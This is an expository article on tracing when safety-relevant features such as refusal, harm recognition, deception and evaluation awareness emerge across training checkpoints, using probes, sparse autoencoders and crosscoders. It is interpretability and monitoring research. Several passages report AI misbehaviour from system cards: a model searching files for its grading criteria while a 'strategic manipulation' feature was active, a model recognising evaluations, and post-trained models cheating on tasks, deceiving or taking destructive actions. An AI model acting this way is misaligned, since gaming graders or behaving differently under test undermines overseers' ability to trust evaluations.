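# Tracing when safety-relevant features and circuits emerge across training checkpoints

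## What does it mean to date a feature?

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Developers can save a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, at any step. Each checkpoint is a working model, so researchers can give it text and record both its output and its internal computations. Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behaviour from those computations, has mostly studied only the final checkpoint. To date a feature is to find when during training an internal pattern emerged, such as one that responds to harmful requests or to signs that a conversation is a test. Running the same interpretability tools on earlier checkpoints can show this.

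The date of a feature depends a good deal on what one accepts as evidence that the pattern is there. Researchers use several kinds of evidence, which can be explained with a few terms.

### The stages of training

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes two of the usual post-training steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example dialogues, and in direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns to prefer the better of two candidate answers. Reinforcement learning (RL) often follows, which rewards answers that pass a check, such as correct solutions to maths problems.

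Real training runs have more stages than this. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model family from the Allen Institute for AI that was trained first on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then on 100 billion tokens of selected material such as maths and code ("midtraining"), and then on 50 or 100 billion more to extend the length of text it can handle. SFT, DPO and RL followed. The team deliberately included instruction data and reasoning traces in the midtraining mix, so the "base model" that enters post-training has already been trained on text written in the manner of an assistant. A refusal feature in that base model therefore need not come from ordinary web pages.

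Researchers disagree about how much post-training adds. According to the influential superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns what it knows in pretraining, and post-training mainly teaches it a format and a style. Dating features is one way to test this hypothesis, because if it is right, most safety-relevant features should date from pretraining, and later stages should mostly change how the model uses them.

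### Activations, features and circuits

As a model processes text, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation for every token at every layer. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, each activation in the main pathway has 768 entries. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a researcher can read the total at any depth.

Single entries in an activation vector are hard to interpret because one artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for directions in the whole vector space. A feature, in this usage, is a pattern in the activations that responds to a recognisable property of the input. Researchers usually model it as a direction, and the further an activation extends along that direction, the more strongly the property is present. Refusal is the standard safety example. Adding one particular direction to the activations steers a model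 towards refusing, and subtracting it steers the model away. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that finding such a direction does not show that it is the only representation of refusal, or a complete one. Tracing when the direction emerges therefore dates only one candidate representation of refusal.

A circuit is a set of model components and connections that carry out a computation. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which lets a model given the sequence A B C A B predict C. One attention head (a component that moves information between positions) records which token came before each position, and another uses that record to find what followed the earlier A B. The induction circuit is also an early example of a circuit that researchers successfully dated. Barez and colleagues report that in the models of the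 original study it formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, as the models' use of earlier context improved sharply.

### Two instruments

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from a model's activations. To build one for harmfulness, a researcher collects activations on harmful and harmless requests and fits a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The usual score is AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

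A probe finds only what its builder chose to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) works without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here each d is a direction in the dictionary and each f measures how active that feature is on the current token. Nearly all the f's are zero on any one token, hence "sparse". The dictionaries have many more features than the activation vector has entries. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) uses a dictionary of 98,304 features for Pythia-160M, or 128 for every entry in the vector. People then label the features by looking at the text that activates them most. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) describes a feature in Pythia-1B that responds to plural nouns for people,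 such as "students" and "bloggers".

Features in dictionaries learned separately at two checkpoints are numbered independently, so feature 500 in one has no automatic match in the other. A crosscoder avoids this problem by learning a single dictionary for several checkpoints at once, with a separate direction for each feature at each checkpoint. The length of that direction, the decoder norm, serves as a measure of how strongly the feature is present at that checkpoint.

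### Which features, and why their dates matter

Safety-relevant features here include those that represent whether a request is dangerous and whether the model is about to refuse it. They also include features related to deception and concealment. Anthropic's system card (the test report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a feature that its researchers labelled "strategic manipulation", which was active while the model searched a file system for the criteria for grading its task.

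The remaining group concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation that it is being tested. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, good test results are weaker evidence of how it behaves in use. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives some reason to worry about this. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that when researchers suppressed features linked to the artificial look of test scenarios, misaligned behaviour became more frequent in some cases, though the model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models. For the later Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic judged that internal representations could largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on behaviour so far.

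All of this could in principle come from the finished model alone, and most safety testing uses that model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports that the tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons used the final production snapshot or a version trained from it with the harmlessness safeguards removed. This raises the question of why earlier checkpoints are worth studying.

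One reason to date a feature is to find what caused it. If a concealment feature is absent before RL and present afterwards, the RL tasks are the place to look; if it was already there at the end of pretraining, changing those tasks may not remove it. Another reason is early warning. Barez and colleagues cite cases where an internal structure formed before the ability it supports, such as attention patterns that track syntax and appear before scores on grammar tests improve. A developer who could see the same for deception would have time to act. But they also point out that nearly all such evidence is retrospective: researchers found the structure in the finished model and then traced it back through saved checkpoints, which is easier than recognising it in advance. A third reason, which they take from earlier work by Naomi Saphra, is that analysing only the final checkpoint can lead researchers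 to get a structure's function or origin wrong. This matters to anyone who wants to understand the model, even if they aren't worried about it.

### Four kinds of onset

An onset is the first checkpoint at which a stated measure passes a stated threshold. Researchers commonly use at least four measures for a single property, and each captures a different aspect of it.

- The probe onset is the first checkpoint at which a probe can read the property from the activations. It shows that the information is available to a classifier, which is weaker than showing that the model does anything with it.
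- The dictionary onset is the first checkpoint at which a sparse dictionary contains a feature for the property. Ge and colleagues, for example, counted a feature as present at a snapshot when its decoder norm there exceeded 0.3.
- The ablation onset is the first checkpoint at which removing the feature changes what the model does.
- The behavioural onset is the first checkpoint at which the behaviour itself appears.

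To measure the effect of ablating a feature, Bayazit and colleagues take the log-probability of a wrong next word minus that of the correct one, set the feature to zero, and record how much the difference grows. The same measure works for refusal if a refusing opening replaces the correct word and a compliant opening replaces the wrong one. An increase then means that the feature had been pushing the model towards refusal.

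Suppose a developer trains a small model on data that includes refusals and saves five checkpoints. At each checkpoint, a researcher fits a new probe for harmful requests, reads the decoder norm of a harm feature from a crosscoder (as a fraction of its largest value), measures the effect of ablating that feature, and counts how often the model refuses harmful requests.

| Measure (invented data) | 1k steps | 2k | 4k | 8k | 16k | Threshold | Onset |
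|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe AUROC | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 2k |
| Relative decoder norm | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.3 | 4k |
| Ablation effect | 0 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8k |
| Refusal rate | 1% | 1% | 2% | 12% | 70% | 50% | 16k |

Steps 2k, 4k, 8k and 16k are all defensible dates for when this model learned to recognise harm. Someone who wants early warning would care most about the period between 2k and 16k, when the information was already readable but the refusal rate had not yet reached half. Someone deciding which feature to monitor would care more about step 8k, because the feature had almost no effect on the output before then.

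The onset dates also depend on the thresholds. Raising the probe's threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 moves its onset to 4k, the same as the dictionary onset. Lowering the refusal threshold from 50% to 10% moves the behavioural onset to 8k, the same as the ablation onset. Each crossing happened between two saved steps, so an onset of "4k" means after 2k and by 4k.

Judging by the table, the harm feature also accounts for only some of the refusals at 16k. An effect of 0.6 in natural logarithms divides the odds of refusal by about 1.8. If refusing and complying were the only outcomes, and every prompt moved by the same amount, ablation would lower the refusal rate from 70% to about 56%. Most of the refusals would remain, presumably produced by other features.

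The order in the example is plausible for many properties but not guaranteed. A dictionary can miss a feature that a probe finds, and a model can start refusing without using the chosen feature. Barez and colleagues stress that internal and behavioural changes need not coincide or be equally abrupt. A sudden jump in ability can come from gradual changes in many components, in which case there is no sharp internal date to find. Their definition of a feature is also stricter than the one used here, because it requires the pattern both to predict the concept and to influence related behaviour. Read strictly, that definition means the invented feature emerges at 8k and the earlier readings are signs of something still forming.

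Real models can also contain information that a probe can read but that the models don't use in their answers. Laubrock gave base models statements with and without negation and asked whether they were true. Probes for truth scored at or near the maximum in every model, but the answers of several base models did not reflect the truth until post-training. For those models, a researcher would date the representation of truth to pretraining using the probes, but later using the answers.

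### The models that make this possible

This work requires saved checkpoints, but most developers who release a model release only the final weights. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the second generation of OLMo models, argues that final weights alone cannot support many kinds of research into how language models behave.

The pretraining studies described so far use the Pythia suite more than any other. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They trained one model of each size on the Pile, a public corpus, and another on the Pile with near-duplicates removed. They published 154 checkpoints for each model. By their count, the most any earlier suite offered was 30, and several offered one. Within each version of the corpus, all sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, and the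 released tools reconstruct exactly which text went into each step. A researcher who finds that a feature appeared between two checkpoints can therefore look up the text the model was trained on in between.

The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints limits what researchers can date with them. The first is at step 0, before any learning, followed by ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart. Induction circuits formed between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the models mentioned earlier, and that window would contain only one Pythia checkpoint. The gap between the checkpoints at steps 512 and 1,000 is also a problem, because it spans about a billion tokens and Ge and colleagues found that most features that arise during training begin to form around step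 1,000.

Pythia has no assistant stage, so it is poorly suited to studying refusal as users encounter it. The OLMo series fills much of that gap. The first release, described in *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 intermediate pretraining checkpoints, saved every 1,000 steps, for models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. Later releases added post-training snapshots. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used four public snapshots of each OLMo 2 model at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters (base, after SFT, after DPO and final). For the 1-billion model, it also used one from the RL stage. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues say they released all intermediate checkpoints as well as the model at the end of each stage.

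Olmo 3's developers also trained three lines of models from the same base: one reasons at length before answering, one answers directly, and one goes straight to RL without SFT or DPO. If a feature appeared in all three lines but not in the base model, imitation of example dialogues would be unlikely to fully explain it. However, the models have at most 32 billion parameters and are well behind the frontier in ability. Dates are also very coarse when a stage has only one public snapshot, since comparing the SFT and DPO snapshots can show that a change happened during DPO, but not when during that stage.

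### What frontier developers have reported

Outsiders have no checkpoints for the most capable models, so they depend on what developers choose to publish. Anthropic's reports deal with post-training and the base model it starts from.

According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more aware of evaluations as post-training went on, and that SAE features related to evaluations were active more often. *Transformer* quotes the company's conclusion that the model's "internal recognition of evaluation scenarios grew more salient during training".

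For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's researchers chose SAE features for concepts that included deception, unsafe behaviour and evaluation awareness. They periodically sampled transcripts from post-training and flagged those on which a feature was more active than on 99% of a reference set. An automated system sorted the flagged transcripts, and people read the most worrying ones. This method monitors features more than it dates them, since a feature can become active more often because either the model or its training tasks have changed, and the transcripts alone don't show which.

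A second analysis in the same system card avoids that problem by giving the base and post-trained models the same opening text. Directions associated with emotions were mostly about as active in both models, while those associated with rigour were more active after post-training. The researchers also had each model continue transcripts cut off just before a misaligned action. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and acted overeagerly more often than the base model, but deceived and took destructive actions somewhat less often. The researchers had little success tracing these differences to particular features, partly because a feature's effect on behaviour often changed during post-training. If a feature in such a model is dated by its ablation onset, the effect measured there could disappear or change sign a few snapshots later.

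These studies compare a base model with the finished one, so they can show whether a change came before or during post-training. None of them dates a feature within the pretraining of a frontier model.

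## How do sparse autoencoders follow a feature between checkpoints?

A sparse autoencoder describes a model at one checkpoint. To find when a feature emerged, a researcher has to decide which entry in the step-10,000 dictionary, if any, is the same feature as a given entry in the step-1,000 dictionary. The three main methods are to use one dictionary for all checkpoints, match separate dictionaries after training them, or initialize each dictionary from the previous one.

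### What the autoencoder computes

An SAE rebuilds an activation x as a constant plus a sum of decoder directions d, each multiplied by its feature's activity f. The encoder works out the f's:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + cᵢ)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so feature i is active only when x extends far enough along the encoder's direction wᵢ. If x̂ is the rebuilt activation and b the constant, training adjusts the w's, c's, d's and b to make this loss small, on average over many tokens:

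loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₙ(x))

The squared term is the reconstruction error. The other term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes most of the f's to zero, and λ sets its strength. Each d has to have length 1, since otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking the f's and lengthening the d's. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this version. Many other SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest f's on each token (32, say), set the rest to zero and minimise the reconstruction error alone.

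Matching features between separate dictionaries takes more than renumbering them, because the dictionaries don't always contain the same features. Xu and colleagues point out that even two SAEs trained on the same activations from the same model can end up with different features. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, consider matching error-prone for this reason. If a feature is in the dictionary for step 10,000 but not in the one for step 1,000, the model may have learned it in between, or the earlier SAE may have missed it.

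### One dictionary for every checkpoint

The simplest solution is to train an SAE at one checkpoint, usually the last, and apply it unchanged to activations from the others. Feature 500 then has the same w and d at every checkpoint, so there is no need to match features between checkpoints. Anthropic has used one SAE this way across post-training snapshots.

In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) applied the method to 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. They gave the model 26,074 exam questions from two benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, and kept the activation at the last token of each. Their SAE had only 512 features and k = 1, so exactly one feature was active per question. A language model labelled each feature, and the team kept only labels with at most one error on ten test examples. They then measured the share of labelled concepts active at each checkpoint.

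The share stayed below 3% for the first 1,000 steps and exceeded 99% by the end. Concepts from physics, mathematics, economics, law and philosophy showed some activity from the first steps, while history, biology, chemistry and business stayed at zero until about step 10,000. The study did not compare these academic concepts with features for single words, so it can't show whether conceptual features emerge later than single-word features.

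The dates may be unreliable for two reasons. First, with k = 1, some feature has to be active on every question, even when the model has learned almost nothing, so the early activity in physics may not reflect any representation of physics. Second, the share of active concepts fell by 31.8 percentage points between steps 20,000 and 30,000, then rose by 55.9 points over the next 10,000 steps. Sawmya and colleagues suggest the model was reorganising its features or training was temporarily less effective. Another possibility is that the model still distinguished these subjects at step 30,000, but along directions that the final dictionary did not contain.

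He and colleagues found that an SAE trained on the rows of the unembedding matrix, or readout, from Pythia-160M's final checkpoint reconstructed those rows well but failed on early checkpoints. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and the model scores a possible next token by multiplying its row with the last hidden state. The other studies described here decompose activations rather than weights, and activations may behave differently, but a dictionary of late directions is likely to describe early activations poorly too. Anyone who dates features with a frozen SAE should therefore report its reconstruction error at every checkpoint. Where the error is high, an inactive feature is weak evidence that the property is absent.

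### A separate dictionary for each checkpoint

Training a new SAE at each checkpoint avoids this failure, because each dictionary is fitted to the activations it describes. Some questions can be answered without matching features between checkpoints. In *How LLMs Learn*, Inaba, Inui and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on six checkpoints of a 1.8-billion-parameter Japanese-English model, from step 10 to step 988,240, and compared how common different types of feature were at each one.

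Among the 100 features labelled by hand at each checkpoint, most early ones responded to fragments with no clear pattern. Token-level features, which respond to one particular token, became more common towards the middle of training. One at step 10,000 responds to "known" in phrases such as "also known as". Concept-level features became more common later, including one in the final model that responds to definitions of terms in both languages. With so few labels and checkpoints a factor of ten apart, this order is more credible than any precise timing. The method also doesn't show when an individual feature emerged.

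Another drawback of separate SAEs is that they can use many more features per vector than a crosscoder. On Pythia-160M's readout, He and colleagues found that SAEs with 8,192 features used 11 to 14% of them on each row, while a crosscoder of the same width used about 2.5%, with similar reconstruction quality. The comparison is not quite even, because the SAEs trained for 100 passes through the data and the crosscoder for 300. But if a thousand features combine to describe each vector, many different combinations are possible, and two dictionaries are probably less likely to learn the same one. Fixing k at 32 prevents this density but makes reconstruction somewhat worse.

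Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, matched features between separate SAEs. They identified a feature by when it is active, and ignored its direction. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Run the same 20,000 tokens through the model at two successive checkpoints and record how active every feature is on every token.
2. Compute the correlation between each feature at the earlier checkpoint and each feature at the later one.
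3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation, using a standard method called the Hungarian algorithm.
4. Accept a pair only if its correlation is at least 0.5. An active later feature without a partner counts as born, and an earlier feature without one counts as dead if it is no longer active.

Repeating this along the whole series gives each feature a lineage, from its birth to its last match.

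The pairing step maximizes the total correlation across all pairs, so it may not match a feature with the one it most resembles. Suppose features A and B exist at one checkpoint and X and Y at the next, with these invented correlations: A–X 0.8, A–Y 0.7, B–X 0.75 and B–Y 0.1. Pairing A with X would leave B with Y, for a total of 0.9. The algorithm instead pairs A with Y and B with X, for a total of 1.45, so Y is treated as the continuation of A even though X resembles A more. One-to-one pairing also cannot represent a feature that splits in two, so one of the halves appears to be a new feature.

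A cut-off of 0.5 is also fairly loose. If A correlates at 0.5 with X, and X at 0.5 with a feature Z at a third checkpoint, the correlation between A and Z can be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. A researcher who wants to date a feature should directly compare the first and last features in its lineage.

### A life history of features in Pythia

Stecher and colleagues studied Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M at seven checkpoints: steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000. They trained SAEs at four layers of each model, with 64 features for every entry in the activation vector.

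The number of new features that appeared per step fell about 40-fold after the first 1,000 steps (roughly 1% of training), then about another tenfold over the rest of training. Features that were active on a wide range of tokens at step 1,000 were far more likely to last. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted to the end of training, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest quarter.

The early burst of new features is probably real, since Ge and colleagues also found that most features begin to form around step 1,000. But its timing within the first 1% of training is unknown, because the study used no checkpoints between steps 0 and 1,000, although Pythia provides ten in that range. Later gaps between checkpoints are as long as 40,000 steps, and the count misses any feature that appeared and disappeared within one. This makes the later rate of new features look lower than it was.

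The study concentrates on persistent carriers, features with a stable lineage in at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. Pythia-160M had 51 and Pythia-410M had 49, of which 73% and 59%, respectively, were already present at step 1,000. This early start follows partly from the definition, since a feature first seen at step 80,000 can appear in only three of the six checkpoints. When Stecher and colleagues required a stable lineage in all six, every carrier necessarily dated from step 1,000.

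### Firing patterns and directions

A feature's firing pattern is which tokens it is active on and how strongly. The carriers' firing patterns were already close to their final form at step 1,000. Their decoder directions at that step were almost unrelated to their final directions, and kept changing through the rest of training.

To measure how much the directions matter, the researchers gave the carriers in the finished model their decoder directions from step 1,000 and left everything else unchanged. Loss rose by 0.96 nats per token in the 160M model and 0.61 in the 410M model, slightly more than when the carriers were removed. (A nat is the unit of loss when logarithms are natural; a rise of 0.96 divides the probability of the correct next token by about 2.6, on a geometric average.) A dictionary taken from one checkpoint can therefore give badly wrong directions for another, even for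 features whose firing patterns barely change.

The way features were selected weakens the claim that firing patterns settle before directions. Carriers are defined as features whose firing patterns stay similar from one checkpoint to the next, while their directions were free to vary. Matching features by direction would select for stable directions instead. The result still shows that some features keep their firing patterns while their directions change a great deal, which is enough to cause problems for a frozen SAE.

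Stecher and colleagues also tried to predict at step 1,000 which features would become carriers, using only firing patterns. Given a future carrier and another feature, their classifier ranked the carrier higher about 80% of the time in Pythia-160M and 83% in Pythia-410M. It is much less reliable for choosing which features to monitor. Of the 37 features it ranked highest in Pythia-160M, only four became carriers, about nine times the rate expected by chance.

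### Do long-lived features matter more?

The researchers arranged features in a hierarchy, placing a broader feature above a narrower one when the broader one was active on most of the tokens where the narrower one was active. For example, a feature for sentence openings such as "Although" and "However" sits above several narrower ones. By the end of training, 64% of active features in Pythia-160M and 53% in Pythia-410M had a carrier above them in a hierarchy.

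They then removed whole groups of features at all four layers at once and measured how much the loss rose. One comparison group held shorter-lived features from the same layers and hierarchy level as the carriers. Another held "leaves", features with nothing below them in the hierarchy, chosen to be active about as often as the carriers.

| Features removed | Pythia-160M (nats, 95% interval) | Pythia-410M (nats, 95% interval) |
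|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | +0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | +0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Shorter-lived, same level | +0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | +0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | +0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

In the 160M model, the intervals for carriers and shorter-lived features overlap widely, so the difference could be noise. In the 410M model they are far apart, which is the study's best evidence that long-lived features matter more. But in that model the leaves, which were supposed to be unimportant, also matter more than the shorter-lived features at the carriers' level. The study's headline figure, that carriers have 91 times the effect of leaves, applies only to the 160M model, where the leaves' effect is indistinguishable from zero.

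In Pythia-160M, removing the 19 carriers that were hardest to interpret raised the loss by 0.91 nats. These were mostly features for broken characters and fragments of text encoding. Removing the other 32, which have recognisable meanings, raised the loss by 0.001. How much a feature helps predict ordinary text is therefore a poor guide to whether a safety researcher should care about it.

The method also excludes most features of that kind. A feature counted as active only if it responded to at least 100 of the 20,000 sampled tokens (0.5%). In the final Pythia-160M checkpoint, about 2,400 of the nearly 200,000 features across the four SAEs met this threshold. The sample came from the Pile, where harmful requests and refusals presumably make up much less than 0.5% of tokens. Dating a refusal feature this way would require a sample with many refusals.

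Stecher and colleagues trained each SAE on only about 256,000 tokens according to the paper's stated settings, or half that according to another figure in the paper. Inaba and colleagues used more than 100 million. Stecher and colleagues repeated the work with other random seeds and with longer SAE training, and the number of carriers changed by at most 12% between seeds.

An SAE can be badly misleading about how a model's features change. At the last layer of Pythia-160M, the number of active features fell from 612 to 39 between steps 80,000 and 120,000, while the model's loss continued to improve. The model had evidently kept much of what it represented there, but its activations had collapsed into a small number of dimensions that the SAE could not describe. By the end, replacing the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more damage than replacing them with their average.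 Ten times more training still left the SAE with only 38 active features. Without the reconstruction check, the model would have appeared to lose most of its features at that layer.

### Starting each dictionary from the last

In December 2024, before the checkpoint crosscoders of 2025, Xu and colleagues proposed a way to avoid matching features between checkpoints. Their method, SAE-Track, trains an SAE at the first checkpoint, then starts each later SAE from the weights of the one before. Feature 500 in each SAE therefore starts as feature 500 in the previous one. For Pythia-410M, the first SAE needed 300 million tokens of training, and most later ones needed only 15 million.

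The method relies on activations changing slowly during training. Xu and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, one training step moves an activation by less than ηLG, where η is the learning rate, G is the largest possible gradient and L measures how sharply activations respond to the weights. They acknowledge that real training may not meet these assumptions. Most public Pythia checkpoints are also 1,000 steps apart, which makes the bound between them 1,000 times larger.

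A feature can keep its number from one checkpoint to the next while its meaning changes. In Xu and colleagues' study, one feature responded at first to the word "firm" in any sense, but by the end only to "firm" meaning a company. Others changed to a different word or concept. Xu and colleagues concede that strict tracking is impractical and describe SAE-Track as a tool for studying how features change in general.

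They also devised a measure that depends less on the numbering. For each feature in the final SAE, they took the 25 tokens, in context, that activated it most, and followed the model's activations on those same tokens back through training:

progress at step t = (average similarity among the feature's 25 activations) − (average similarity among activations on random tokens)

This measure compares activations with each other at the same checkpoint, so it still works if the model has since changed the direction it uses for a feature. Token-level features had high values from the start, probably because even an untrained network gives similar activations to repeated copies of one word. Concept-level features started lower and rose gradually. Inaba and colleagues also found that token-level features came before concept-level ones, but they found few recognisable token-level features in the earliest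 checkpoints. The studies used different models and layers, which may explain the difference.

SAE-Track also found that decoder directions kept drifting after a feature's meaning had settled, which supports the finding of Stecher and colleagues. The directions drifted even though each SAE starts with the previous SAE's directions, which should bias the method towards stability. Some of the drift could come from the additional SAE training. Xu and colleagues saw the same overall pattern when they ran the series backwards, from the final checkpoint to the first.

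### The readout changes as well

The parts of the model that read these directions also change during training. He et al. found that this readout changes most in Pythia between about steps 512 and 1,600. At step 512 in Pythia-6.9B, a probe on the hidden state could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural with nearly perfect accuracy, but the model's own choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are" was still at chance.

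To test whether the readout's speed of learning affects such gaps, they trained three small models that differed only in the readout's learning rate. A higher rate made the readout's features peak earlier and closed the gap between hidden states and outputs sooner, while the final losses differed by at most 0.06 nats. Each setting had only one run, at 31 million parameters, but the results suggest that when a behaviour appears very early in pretraining, the timing can partly reflect how quickly the readout learns. This is less of a problem for refusal learned in post-training, because the lag had largely closed long before pretraining ended.

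### What each design can date

| Design | What identifies a feature over time | What it can date | What it cannot date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One SAE, applied unchanged | A fixed direction | When activations first align with a known feature | Features missing from that SAE, or earlier versions in other directions |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | Nothing | When a type of feature becomes common | Any individual feature |
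| Separate SAEs, matched | Similar activity on the same text | Births and deaths, to within one gap between checkpoints | Features too rare in the sample, and splits or mergers |
| SAE-Track | An inherited place in the dictionary | Gradual changes in meaning and direction | A clean onset, since an entry exists before it has its final meaning |

An auditor who finds a refusal feature in a finished model may want to know when it emerged. A frozen SAE will tend to date the feature too late if the model first represented refusal along another direction. Matching can also date it too late if an earlier SAE missed the feature, or too early if loose matches connect it to something unrelated. With SAE-Track, the auditor would have to read the examples that activate the entry at each checkpoint and judge when it began to mean refusal. Following a fixed set of refusals back through training, as in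 Xu and colleagues' progress measure, is a useful check on all of these dates because it needs an SAE only to choose the examples.

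## How do crosscoders compare many checkpoints at once?

Following a feature across checkpoints with SAEs requires a rule for deciding when two dictionary entries are the same feature. A crosscoder has this rule built in because it uses a single dictionary for all checkpoints. Each feature is identified by the text it is active on, and its direction can vary between checkpoints. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method to follow features through a model's layers and to compare different models. It suits training histories because Stecher and colleagues found that some features keep their firing patterns while their directions change a great deal.

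### The equations

Let aₜ(x) be the activation on token x at checkpoint t. The crosscoder takes in the activations from all the checkpoints and computes a single list of feature activities:

f(x) = σ(Σₜ Wₜaₜ(x) + b)

Here Wₜ holds the encoder weights for checkpoint t, b is a constant, and σ is ReLU or a similar function. Each checkpoint has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activation from the shared list:

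âₜ(x) = bₜ + f₁(x)d₁ₜ + f₂(x)d₂ₜ + f₃(x)d₃ₜ + …

So feature 1 has one activity on the token but a separate direction, d₁ₜ, at every checkpoint. Training minimises this loss, on average over many tokens:

loss = Σₜ ‖aₜ(x) − âₜ(x)‖² + λ Σₜ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢₜ‖

The loss now sums the reconstruction error over checkpoints, and its sparsity penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the norm of its decoder direction at each checkpoint. Unlike the SAE directions described earlier, these directions can have any length.

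If the model at checkpoint t does not represent feature i, a nonzero decoder vector adds something to âₜ that is not in the real activation. This increases both the error and the penalty, so training pushes the decoder norm towards zero at that checkpoint. If the model does represent the feature, a norm of zero leaves part of the activation unexplained. Training then keeps the norm above zero if doing so reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

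This only works well if the penalty takes a feature's norm at each checkpoint separately and adds them up. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that a single norm computed over both models at once does not produce features exclusive to one of them. If a feature has norm 1.2 at one checkpoint, a stray norm of 0.02 at another adds 0.02 to the sum but less than 0.0002 to the combined length, √(1.2² + 0.02²), so penalizing the combined length barely pushes the stray norm toward zero.

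### An example with three checkpoints

For example, a feature might have an activity of 2.0 on some token, and decoder norms of 0.02 at an early checkpoint, 0.6 at a middle one and 1.2 at a late one.

| | Early | Middle | Late | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder norm | 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.2 | |
| Contribution (2.0 × norm) | 0.04 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.64 |
| tanh of the contribution | 0.04 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.86 |

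The feature's penalty on this token is 3.64, before multiplying by λ. (The last row belongs to a different penalty, explained below.) To compare two checkpoints, Bayazit and colleagues use the relative decoder norm:

relative norm = later norm / (earlier norm + later norm)

A relative norm near 0 means the feature is specific to the earlier checkpoint, 0.5 means it is equally strong at both, and a value near 1 means it is specific to the later one. Comparing the late checkpoint with the early one gives 1.2/1.22, or 0.98, so the feature looks new. But comparing the middle checkpoint with the early one gives 0.97, although the feature had only half its final strength by then. The relative norm is good for sorting features into old, shared and new, but it is a poor measure of how far a new feature has developed. The norms themselves are more useful for that.

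He and colleagues point out that multiplying a feature's activities by a constant and dividing all its decoder norms by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged. The height of a feature's norm curve is therefore arbitrary, and only its shape is meaningful. In the example, an activity of 5.0 with norms of 0.008, 0.24 and 0.48 would give the same contributions and the same penalty, but a fixed threshold of 0.3 would move the onset from the middle checkpoint to the late one. He and colleagues avoid this problem by dividing each curve by its maximum. Ge and colleagues rescale their curves in the same way for plotting, but their formula for a feature's lifetime, as written, applies the threshold of 0.3 to the raw norm.

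### Adapting the method to 32 checkpoints

Memory and computation grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints, so Ge and colleagues used 32 of Pythia's 154. They took all 20 from before step 10,000 and 12 from the rest of training. They trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 800 million tokens from SlimPajama, a general text corpus. The dictionary for the 6.9B model had 32,768 features, a third as many as the largest one for the 160M model.

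Ge and colleagues changed two parts of the basic design. The first is the rule for when a feature is active. In the basic version, a feature active on a token is active at every checkpoint, however small its decoder norm. In their version, each feature has one value z per token, shared across checkpoints, and is active at a checkpoint only if z times its decoder norm there exceeds a learned threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the feature in the example would be inactive at the early checkpoint, where its contribution is 0.04, and active at the other two. This rule leaves the norm of an absent feature slightly above zero, so dating a feature's emergence always requires a cut-off.

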